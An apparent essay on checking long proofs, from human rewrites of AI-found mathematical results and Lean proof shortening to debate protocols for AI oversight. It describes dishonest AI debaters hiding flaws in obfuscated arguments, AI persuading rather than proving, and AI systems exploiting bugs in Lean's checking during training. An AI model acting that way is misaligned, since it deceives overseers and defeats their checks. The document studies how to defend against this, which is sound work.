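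The model produced the mathematics in the AI proof in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the presentation. The nine mathematicians started from that edited version and changed the argument itself.

Both versions build their points from number systems that extend the integers, and both need many numbers in those systems with absolute value exactly 1. The count of such numbers must outgrow a penalty that is multiplied by a roughly fixed factor with each added dimension. In the model's construction, each of t chosen primes contributes a factor of 2 per dimension, so together they contribute 2ᵗ per dimension. The model therefore needed many primes and had to prove that suitable number systems exist in which all of them factor in a special way.

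After reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that one prime was enough. Allowing powers of that prime up to k contributes a factor of k + 1, and k can be as large as necessary without changing the number systems, so the reader no longer has to check a delicate balance between the number of primes and the size of the penalty.

The remaining condition is easy to check in Alon and colleagues' example. A standard theorem guarantees an infinite family of number systems if a certain group with d generators has at most d²/4 relations between them. The example has five generators and at most six relations, which is below the limit of 5²/4 = 6.25. They also switched from families built in steps of 3 to families built in steps of 2, which are simpler to write down. They don't know why the model chose 3, although it mentioned possible "nuisances" with 2 in its reasoning trace.

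The simpler construction is the easiest proof to check, but it gives a very weak explicit result, with δ equal to about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With that δ, the guaranteed number of pairs reaches twice the number of points, n, only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. The model's proof gave no explicit value of δ. The strongest result, δ = 0.014, comes from a different argument in Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

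Victor Wang, another of the nine, writes that verification went relatively smoothly because the complete argument fits into a few pages for a reader with a semester or two of graduate algebraic number theory. He suspects people would have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer. But a specialist may not have needed the shorter version, since Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the solution, was quickly convinced.

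How much of a proof readers can reconstruct also depends on what they already know. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert rebuild it. The hints here might start with "look for a counterexample" and later suggest number systems of increasing size. Gowers guesses that the list would be fairly short, because much of the machinery was already in the literature. His measure concerns finding a proof, but it also explains why a few lines can be enough for a number theorist and useless to a geometer who hasn't met the machinery.

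Melanie Matchett Wood criticises the AI paper for not properly citing closely related earlier work. Citations give credit, but they also help an auditor, who can rely on a published theorem instead of checking a new proof of it. Wood also warns that we can't tell from one success how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong, and that convincing people may often be easier for them than finding a correct argument.

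### Verify first, simplify afterwards

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song describe a similar division of labour in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network without using randomness, which had been an open problem for decades. According to the passage quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, OpenAI's 6.2 Astra model generated all the main ideas, and the three researchers carefully verified its work before simplifying and clarifying it.

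Khanna and colleagues had to audit the long, unclear proof before they simplified it. The simplification saves later readers effort, but it couldn't have spared Khanna and colleagues the first audit. A rewrite can also introduce mistakes, as Morgan and Tian's did, so the new version needs checking even if the old one was right.

Some rewrites keep little of the original argument. For *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra suggested that an earlier result could be strengthened and provided an approach. The paper's authors examined that approach and then developed a proof with what they call "a substantially different structure", so checking the model's argument and checking the published theorem were largely separate tasks.

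People also rewrite proofs that machines have already checked. The AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speedups, came with a Lean certificate, but Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan still wrote an exposition for human readers. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson admits he does not yet understand the proof but believes it because it has the certificate and experts have gone through it.

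Without such a rewrite, a correct proof can be almost impossible to read. OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper unreadable without AI help. In comments quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she complains that it refers to earlier work without explaining why that work applies despite known impossibility results. She asked Astra what one central component was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper. The paper needed a few more sentences in some places and a better order in others, so cutting pages would not have fixed either problem.

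Formalizing a proof isn't always a quick way to check it. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) used GPT-5 to write proofs for almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. They added a notice that none of the proofs should be taken as correct yet, because formalizing them, partly by hand, was taking much longer than expected. AI systems have since become far better at formalizing proofs.

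Kallel and El Louadi argue that human rewriting explains why mathematicians accepted the May counterexample quickly, while one of OpenAI's Lean-checked proofs from August was still in dispute four weeks later. Two cases can't establish that, and the May result may also have been accepted quickly because it used familiar tools and because the people best placed to judge it had agreed to look at it before the announcement.

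### Compact proofs about neural networks

The choice between checking every case and using a conceptual argument also arises for claims about AI systems. Suppose someone claims that a neural network answers correctly on at least 90% of its possible inputs. One could prove this exhaustively by running the network on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues looked for shorter proofs of such claims, based on how a network works internally.

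"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers trained to pick out the largest number in a list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, a proof by exhaustive case analysis has to check all 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million. The trained networks mostly work by giving the largest number the most weight and copying it to the output. A proof that uses this mechanism can group lists that share a few important numbers and calculate only the worst case in each group. If three numbers define a group, there are at most 64³ groups, about 262,000.

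Shorter proofs guarantee less because they rely on a worst case, which is usually worse than what the network actually does. Running the networks on every input gave an average accuracy of over 99.9%. A proof based on groups of this kind could guarantee only about 95%, and an even shorter one a little over 80%, although the networks were equally accurate throughout.

Much of the loss comes from small approximations adding up. Suppose the network scores the right answer 3 points above the next one, and the proof ignores five small effects, each worth at most 0.7 points. In practice these effects may largely cancel out. But without information about how they interact, the proof has to allow for all five reducing the lead, by a total of 3.5 points, so it can't guarantee the right answer. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained errors as a main obstacle to compact proofs.

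A better explanation of the network can recover some of the lost accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. A loose guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is incomplete, even if the network is working well.

Later work tested the idea on other small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. They tried to prove a useful guarantee about one layer in time proportional to the number of parameters in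 that layer.

To audit an exhaustive proof, the overseer has to confirm that a simple program tried every input and counted the correct answers. A compact proof also requires checking the mathematical argument that each worst case covers the rest of its group. This extra work is unavoidable for large models, because no computer could try every input. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten tokens.

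## Shortening machine-checked proofs written by AI

A shorter proof in Lean establishes exactly the same theorem as a longer one, unlike shorter proofs about neural networks, which guarantee less. Lean is a proof assistant in which AI systems now write many of their mathematical proofs. A Lean proof usually consists of tactics such as "split this into cases" or "simplify". Lean runs the tactics to build a *proof term*, which spells out every inference, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that term against the theorem. Unless the kernel has a bug, it rejects any invalid proof, however long the proof is or however badly an AI model wrote the tactics.

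The overseer still has to make some quick checks. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), by the technology company noze, explains that a file can add its own axioms, and so assume things instead of proving them. The placeholder `sorry` makes Lean accept a lemma without a proof, and a few tactics hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler, which means trusting much more code. A single command lists the axioms behind a theorem. But Myers, in a chat with another Lean user, Rute (2025), warned that confirming that a file proves the stated theorem is more complicated than one might hope, and that AI systems can discover bugs in the checking process during training.

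Length still matters for other reasons. A long proof takes longer to check whenever someone recompiles it, has more lines that an update to Lean's library could break, and is harder for people to learn from. Seed-Prover, an AI prover, solved a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem with a 4,357-line Lean proof that had 16 times as many characters as the informal version.

### Training a model to shorten proofs

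In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to shorten Lean proofs. They measured length in tokens, ignoring comments and line breaks and counting long names the same as short ones, so the model gained nothing by adding or deleting explanatory comments.

Nobody had to write example rewrites, because Lean could check the model's own attempts. In one version of the training, called *expert iteration*, the model tried four rewrites of each of 145,000 proofs and learned from the shortest valid ones, provided they were at least 20% shorter. Another version used reinforcement learning. If the original proof x has |x| tokens and the rewrite y has |y|, the reward was the fraction removed,

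(|x| − |y|) / |x|,

as long as y was valid and no longer than x. Otherwise it was zero. Cutting a proof from 1,097 tokens to 76, as the system did for one problem, would earn 0.93. Neither running time nor clarity affects the reward.

Reinforcement learning shortened proofs more in a single attempt, but expert iteration produced more varied rewrites and did better with 32 attempts. Gu and colleagues therefore used the expert-iteration model for their main procedure. A simple program first deleted tactics that did nothing. The model then wrote 64 rewrites, and the shortest valid one became the starting point for the next round. After six rounds, they ran two more with 1,024 rewrites each.

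They tested this on proofs written by another AI system, Goedel-Prover-V2. The proofs were for 194 problems from miniF2F, a set of school-level and competition problems, and 75 from PutnamBench, which draws on a university competition. The procedure shortened the miniF2F proofs by 87.9% on average and the PutnamBench proofs by 57.2%.

These averages give every proof equal weight, and long proofs shrank proportionally less. Average length fell from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench, so total text fell by 78% and 45%, respectively. Four of Seed-Prover's olympiad proofs shrank by about half, but the longest still had over 20,000 tokens.

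Some of the shortening came from removing repetition. One Putnam proof stated the same formula three times, each nested inside the last, before proving it by induction. The rewrite proves it once and takes 34 tokens instead of 320. But the original named the three earlier values that the induction step uses and the equation that connects them. The rewrite leaves all of that to an automated simplifier, so the proof no longer shows the reader why the step works.

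### When a shorter proof is slower to check

Most of the shortened proofs also ran faster. On PutnamBench, 50 of the 75 sped up by more than 10%, and 22 by more than 50%. Seed-Prover's proofs of two olympiad problems sped up by 25% and 81%. Deleting a useless tactic shortens the proof and saves the time it took to run.

A few proofs became much slower. One of them shows that two positive whole numbers, m and n, add up to at least 72 if their greatest common divisor is 8 and their least common multiple is 112. Both versions use the fact that m × n = 8 × 112 = 896. They assume that the sum is below 72, so neither number exceeds 71, and derive a contradiction in each case.

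The original proof goes through the 71 possible values of m and runs an arithmetic tactic on each, which eliminates all but two. It tries every value of n only for those two, making 213 cases altogether. The shortened proof drops the arithmetic tactic and tries every value of n with every value of m, which makes 5,041 cases. The whole search fits on one line:

`interval_cases m <;> interval_cases n <;> simp_all`

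Checking time rose from 4.9 seconds to 74.6.

A person would probably write m = 8a and n = 8b, where a and b have no common factor and ab = 14. The only options are 1 × 14 and 2 × 7, which give sums of 120 and 72. That argument is short and easy to follow, but the model only made its original proof by cases more compact.

Another problem is to show that if a sequence goes up by 1 at each step and its first 98 terms add up to 137, then the even-numbered terms among them add up to 93. The original proof works out a general formula for the terms and runs in 0.9 seconds. The shortened one tells Lean to write out both sums term by term and solve the resulting equations, which takes 10.8 seconds. This problem also has a neater argument. Each of the 49 even-numbered terms is one more than the term before it, so together they add up to 49 more than the odd-numbered ones, and their sum is (137 + 49)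 / 2 = 93.

In both examples the script got shorter while Lean's work grew, because the name of a tactic costs one token however many cases the tactic creates. Gu and colleagues repeated the eight rounds with a different target. Instead of the rewrite with the fewest tokens, they kept the one with the fewest *heartbeats*, Lean's own count of how much work it has done. They used the same model as before, so only the selection changed. These are the results for the 194 miniF2F proofs:

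| What they minimised | Average length | Average reduction in length | Over 10% faster | Over 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 75 tokens | 87.9% | 114 proofs | 56 proofs |
| Heartbeats | 96 tokens | 81.3% | 138 proofs | 81 proofs |

When heartbeats were the target, no miniF2F proof ended up slower than its original, though the proofs averaged 21 extra tokens. On PutnamBench, the proofs averaged 904 tokens instead of 811, and average heartbeats fell from 221,000 to 111,000. A developer who wants proofs that are quick to check should therefore reward checking speed directly. Length is a fairly good substitute most of the time, but rewarding it can favor short proofs that use slow brute force.

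### Whether people find the shorter proofs easier

*LEANPOLISH* (Bourigault, 2026) takes a more cautious approach, using a mainly conventional program that makes small edits and has Lean check them. The program deletes facts that no later step uses, and wherever a tactic completes part of a proof, it looks for a shorter replacement from a fixed list of 15 tactics. About half of its edits were deletions. One pass removed 19.7% of the tokens from a set of Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs, and repeated passes removed 27.5%. Gu and colleagues used a different sample of proofs, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with these.

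The same program removed only 0.27% when run on part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, which people write and review. It also removed little from the proofs of some other AI provers, including 1.3% for AxiomProver. The amount that can be cut seems to depend more on the prover than on whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

LeanPolish has a rule against some valid edits that would shorten a proof. It generally doesn't replace a line in which the author named a lemma or set out the cases, or swap a specialised tactic for a more general one. Bourigault added this rule to keep proofs maintainable. It probably also helps readers, since it would block many of the rewrites that hide reasoning inside automation.

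Neither study measured whether people understand the shortened proofs better. Gu and colleagues present shortening as a way to make proofs easier to understand, but their experiments measure tokens, running time and the performance of a model trained on the shortened proofs, which scored about 2% higher on miniF2F. Bourigault explicitly makes no claim that the results are more readable. Asking people to explain the argument, or to adapt it to a slightly different theorem, would test understanding better than asking them to find errors, because the kernel has already ruled out invalid steps.

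### The statement still needs a reader

A person still has to compare a Lean proof's formal statement with the intended claim, however long the proof is. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, announced ten results in areas from sphere packing to quantum computing. An internal model found the arguments, people prepared 249 pages of manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

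The release put the formal statements in separate files from the proofs, so an auditor can read the statements on their own. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1.

However, those 55.6 kilobytes contain 218 definitions written for the release. The statement of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a claim about infinite groups, is 223 lines long and contains 22 of these definitions. Kallel and El Louadi think the right reader could read it in an afternoon, but a specialist could need days to confirm that it expresses the conjecture. In the audit formula, the reading term is small, but each new definition is a gap that the reader has to fill by comparing the definition with the standard meaning.

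Definitions also build on one another, so a mistake in one can change the meaning of everything that uses it. The statement about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40 definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and the class NP. If its definition of NP were wrong, a correct proof using that definition might not show that the problem is NP-hard.

One definition in the Connes statement shows what checking the definitions involves. A group has *Kazhdan's property (T)* if it passes a certain test on every Hilbert space (a kind of space that can be infinite-dimensional) on which it can act. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes, and the Lean definition covers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. For a countable group, this seemingly weaker condition is equivalent to the usual one, because a group that fails the test on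 some Hilbert space also fails it on one built from countably many vectors, and the lowest universe contains such spaces. To see this, a reader has to know both the theory of property (T) and how Lean's universes work, and there are 21 more definitions to check.

Mathlib's definitions need less of this work because many people have already examined and used them. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using them wherever they exist. Problems for Lean's own AI formalization benchmark should be possible to state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of additional setup.

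Machine checking may also make errors in the statement harder to notice. Kallel and El Louadi point out that someone who checked a proof line by line would learn along the way whether the statement made sense. When a kernel checks the proof, nobody has to read it that closely. Le Duc and Liberti's method requires a person to compare the formal premises and conclusion with the informal ones, but they worry that people would hardly ever catch a mismatch if they knew Lean had accepted the proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Yuen presumed that the result in Yuen's own field was correct, partly because of the Lean formalization, but needed more time to digest the argument.

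AI systems can do some of the comparison. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), one model translated Lean statements back into literal English and another compared the result with the original claim. This caught a theorem that had lost part of its conclusion, and another missing a condition without which one of its hypotheses would have been meaningless. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used a similar audit, in which the AI was instructed to look for subtle errors in the definitions as well as the statements.

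OpenAI's files are marked "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI system reviewed them. That reviewer could have shared the writer's misunderstandings. Human reviewers are in limited supply, while OpenAI estimates that finding all ten solutions costs roughly $2,000 at its usual prices. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) assesses the evidence for the proofs but does not claim to reconstruct every line.

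### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

Mathematicians can build a *von Neumann algebra* from an infinite group, and it keeps only some of the information about the group. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that the algebra determines the group completely if the group meets two conditions. One is property (T). The other, called ICC, is that the group is infinite and every element x except the identity has infinitely many conjugates gxg⁻¹. OpenAI's model constructed infinitely many different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra.

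A critique by J. L. Nielsen appeared within a day. According to QbitAI reporter Meng Chen (梦晨, 2026), Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups meets neither condition. Nielsen hadn't independently checked whether a second group was ICC. On 13 September, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing the critique, whose abstract calls the disproof invalid and the conjecture open.

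Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique and that commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique also looked machine-written, and its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. As of 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no qualified specialist who had publicly read the 223 lines and explained what they mean.

Nielsen's objections also came with Lean code that compiles. If one file proves that a group is ICC and another proves that it isn't, the files must use different definitions or refer to different groups. Another machine-checked proof can't show which file matches the conjecture.

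Kallel and El Louadi found that the formal statement explicitly includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. They say the dispute is about whether the lemmas that prove this condition apply to the groups actually used, but the kernel would have rejected the proof if they didn't. Nielsen also suggested that the groups in the code might differ from those in the manuscript. That would be an error in the manuscript and wouldn't rescue the conjecture. The serious remaining possibility is that a definition is wrong, such as the one for property (T) or for the algebra.

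That is much less worrying because *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) independently disproves the conjecture with a different pair of groups. Zhou found the construction with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, used Lean to check selected parts, and then checked and rewrote the argument. Another mathematician read the manuscript carefully. Zhou also explains in a few paragraphs why both counterexamples work, which a reader can't learn from the 37,000 lines.

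Each combines a group D, whose elements can be added in any order, with a second group H that moves the elements of D around. The algebra depends on how H moves the points of a space derived from D, but not on how those points are added. The same points can be added in different ways. For example, the four two-bit numbers form one group if addition carries, so that 01 + 01 = 10, and a different group if it doesn't, so that 01 + 01 = 00.

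OpenAI's construction uses carries to make different versions of D that lead to the same algebra. In one version, adding any element to itself gives zero, while in another, some elements must be added four times to reach zero. H has no elements of finite order apart from the identity, so this difference persists in the combined groups. Zhou keeps D and H the same and changes how H acts on D. A specialist can judge this outline quickly, but checking the conditions takes longer. Zhou's proof that the groups have property (T) and are ICC takes about nine pages.

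The conjecture is therefore false. Weisstein's entry on the reference site MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, lists it as disproved by OpenAI's proof and gives the details of the infinite family. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal mathematics, includes a formalization of Zhou's counterexample that still depends on some assumptions. Neither construction settles a narrower version of the conjecture about higher-rank lattices, the geometric groups that inspired the original.

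## Debate, where a judge reads only part of a long argument

Most long arguments have no formal version for a program to check, and many are too long for a person to read in full. *Debate* is a proposed way to audit them, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's mistakes. The overseer, here called the judge, reads only the part of the argument that the systems end up disputing.

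### One path through a tree of claims

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two players each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which player said the most true and useful things. One player wins only if the other loses.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objections and replies, while a full comparison would also cover beaches, temperatures and every other destination. A player who abandons the line for a new one loses. With three sensible replies to every statement, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible debates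 over ten turns, and the judge would read one of them.

One path can be good evidence about the whole tree because each player picks the strongest available reply at every turn. An amateur who can't judge the moves of two Go professionals can still estimate which is better by seeing who wins one game. This works for arguments only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an open empirical question.

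"AI safety via debate" tested a very simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. With six pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits without a debate and 88.9% when two competing players chose which pixels to reveal. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Showing the judge a third fewer pixels lowered its accuracy by about 11 percentage points without debate and by less than 4 with it.

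### Finding one wrong step in a million

Irving and colleagues use repeated halving so that a judge doesn't have to follow a long calculation from the start, even though each step depends on the one before. One debater, Alice, states the final result and the intermediate result at the halfway point. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and the other debater, Bob, says which. Alice then gives the result in the middle of that half, and they continue until a single step is left for the judge to check.

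For example, suppose a calculation starts with 1, and each step doubles the number and subtracts 13 if the result is 13 or more. The correct results of the first eight steps are 2, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 11 and 9. Alice falsely claims that the eighth result is 10.

| Round | Alice's midpoint | Bob's objection | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 after step 4 (true) | Steps 5 to 8 don't turn 3 into 10 | 4 |
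| 2 | 9 after step 6 (false) | Steps 5 and 6 don't turn 3 into 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 after step 5 (true) | Step 6 doesn't turn 6 into 9 | 1 |

The judge doubles 6, gets 12 and rules against Alice. She could have made step 6 correct by claiming 11 after step 5, but then step 5 would have been wrong. Steps 7 and 8 correctly turn 9 into 10, so a judge who checked only those steps would have found no error.

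A calculation of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps takes 20 rounds. Ten rounds leave 1,024 steps in dispute, and ten more leave one. Reading every step at 15 seconds each would take six months without a break. Doubling the number of steps adds only one round.

Debate can in theory settle any question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a program can answer using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the question, however long it takes. Perfect play in a board game with a limited number of turns is one example. Irving and colleagues' theorem is that for every such question there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer if both players play perfectly. The reason is that every PSPACE question q can be put in the form

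there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) is true,

where H is a quick check. Alice chooses the "there is" values, Bob chooses the "for every" values, and the judge runs H once at the end. With only one choice, x₀, this is the class NP. Each further turn adds a layer.

However, perfect play may take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about the number of primes below 2ⁿ. For n = 1,000, the debate takes about 1,000 rounds, and the judge only has to add up the players' counts and test one number at the end. But no computer could count the primes in even the first half of that range, so neither player could know which half to dispute.

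A judge can read even less if Alice writes everything down first. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits read. Alice writes the value of every gate in a circuit, a network of elementary true-or-false operations, and Bob writes the number of a gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, any judge must read at least about log₂ n bits.

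Unlike a probabilistically checkable proof, Alice's text needs no special encoding, because Bob searches for the error instead of relying on chance to find it. But 20 of the 23 bits are only an address, and a person would have to read and understand the disputed claim. The theorem again assumes players with unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Halving fails if Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is false but not which half of her argument contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano saw this happen in debates between people about physics problems (*Debate update*, 2020). Dishonest players could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

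Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one flaw, which neither player can locate. Each step is 99.9% likely to be right. An honest Bob can say only that there is a flaw somewhere. If he guesses which half contains it in each round, he finds it after ten rounds in about one of every 1,000 debates, which is no better than picking a step at random. A judge who samples steps instead would have to check 950 of them to find the flaw 95% of the time.

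Players can be sure that an argument has a flaw without being able to find it. RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes, which nobody knows. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor. A dishonest player can argue that the number has no factors by claiming that none are below some number X and none are above it, then splitting each range again when challenged. The honest player would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which claim to dispute.

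If the judge rejected every long argument that Bob says contains a flaw he can't locate, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long true argument by making that claim. Whether or not Bob is honest, the judge sees a long argument whose steps pass inspection, one player who says there is a mistake and another who denies it. Suppose half of these arguments are sound and the other half each have one flaw in 1,000 steps. After ten random steps pass inspection, the chance that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to 49.7%.

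Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about their physics problems were long too. Two of them contained around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument tree written out. An error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest player. Barnes and Christiano think that is probably too much to expect of judges.

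They trace part of the difficulty to the difference between an expert's reasons and a layperson's. An expert's argument may be short because it uses concepts the judge doesn't have, and the expert may trust those concepts from experience instead of deriving them. Rewriting the argument without them can make it enormously longer, just as removing lemmas can lengthen a formal proof. The judge can then follow each step, but the expert may no longer be able to spot a mistake in it.

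They conclude that a debate can be trusted if the argument is small enough for the players to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. Two later protocols build on these possibilities.

### Making the prover write out every step

*Doubly-efficient debate*, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the argument small enough for an honest player to search. In its simplest form it has three steps:

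1. Alice writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge.
2. Bob reads it and either accepts it or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, and Alice loses if it is wrong.

Suppose a person could settle the question by following a procedure of T steps, some of which call for human judgement. The theorem guarantees that the honest player can win with work proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements the debate needs doesn't depend on T. If the question asks for a solution, such as a plan, Alice also has to supply one and a justification for it.

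An argument of 1,000 steps with one flaw is now easy to defeat, because Bob can check every step by predicting what a person would say about it. The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 is impossible to write, because it would have to rule out around 10³⁰⁸ possible factors one by one. The argument stays long and explicit, but a second AI system, rather than the judge, has to read all of it.

Human judgements are rarely that definite, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for judgements that vary. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, and the players jointly generate a random number that settles the answer for the rest of the argument. Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks her probability is wrong. In their example, Alice excludes a study from a review of research on caffeine and learning, and says that three-quarters of people would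 find a clear flaw in the study. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

This version needs an extra condition, because small errors in many probabilities can add up. Changing the probability of every human judgement by at most ε must change the probability of the final answer by at most Kε, for some number K. The number of human judgements then grows with K² instead of T. For an argument of a million steps, this saves work only if K is well below 1,000.

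With the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step even when K is 1, though a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different constants. The protocol guarantees only that the honest player wins a single debate at least 60% of the time, so the judge has to repeat the debate and take the majority result to be more certain.

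The main limitation is that Alice has to write out her whole argument. A model that writes a program would have to document how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. If the model found its answer by a shortcut that would take trillions of human-sized steps to justify, it couldn't use this protocol.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

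Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to writing out only one path through the argument. Alice is the prover, and Bob is an *estimator* who never has to point to a flaw. The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
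3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities provides provisional answers to the subclaims, and these determine a provisional answer to the claim they support. Alice gains points if Bob's earlier estimate missed that answer in the direction she named, and loses points if it missed in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

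If Alice says an estimate p is too low, her score for that round is proportional to

answer − p,

where the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If she says p is too high, the sign is reversed. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

The scoring lets Bob use his knowledge that the argument contains a flaw. In the argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, suppose Alice splits each claim into ten subclaims. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one.

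| Steps that the claim covers | Bob's probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

If Alice says at the end that Bob was too pessimistic about the last step, she gains 0.001 points in the 99.9% of cases where the step is right and loses 0.999 points in the other 0.1%, so on average she gains nothing. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw as long as his probabilities are good enough that Alice can't improve on them.

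A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates for an argument that is entirely correct. He would then be completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1% wrong about any single step, and a person finally checks him on a single step. To compensate, the protocol gives later rounds more weight. How much more depends on how far Bob can shrink an error about the conclusion by spreading it over the subclaims.

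Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. An argument is *ρ-stable* at a claim if the claim has at most probability ρε of being wrong whenever each of its subclaims has at most probability ε of being wrong. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because Bob can say that exactly one of them fails. But suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the claim is that most of them did. To reverse that majority, Bob has to overturn at least a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is only 4, whether there are thirty studies or three thousand.

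The theorem has two parts, for an argument that the players split d times. An honest prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is ρ-stable throughout, scores at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, there is an estimator who can hold the average score to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can make smaller by doing more computation. A prover who is wrong about a fifth of the questions therefore scores about a fifth less than an honest one, if η is small enough. The estimator's work also grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims but over a billion for ten, so Alice has to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

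A longer argument can be easier to audit than a shorter one if it is stable, meaning that its claims can still hold when some of their subclaims fail. Suppose Alice splits each claim into three true subclaims, six times over, which gives 3⁶ = 729 basic claims. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels of splitting and ρ depends on how many of its subclaims each claim needs. If every claim needs all three, ρ is 3 and ρᵈ is 729. If any two are enough, ρ is 1.5 and ρᵈ is about 11. In the second case, deleting the third subclaim everywhere as redundant would shorten the argument to 64 basic claims, but each claim would then need both remaining subclaims, so ρ would be 2 and ρᵈ would rise from about 11 to 64.

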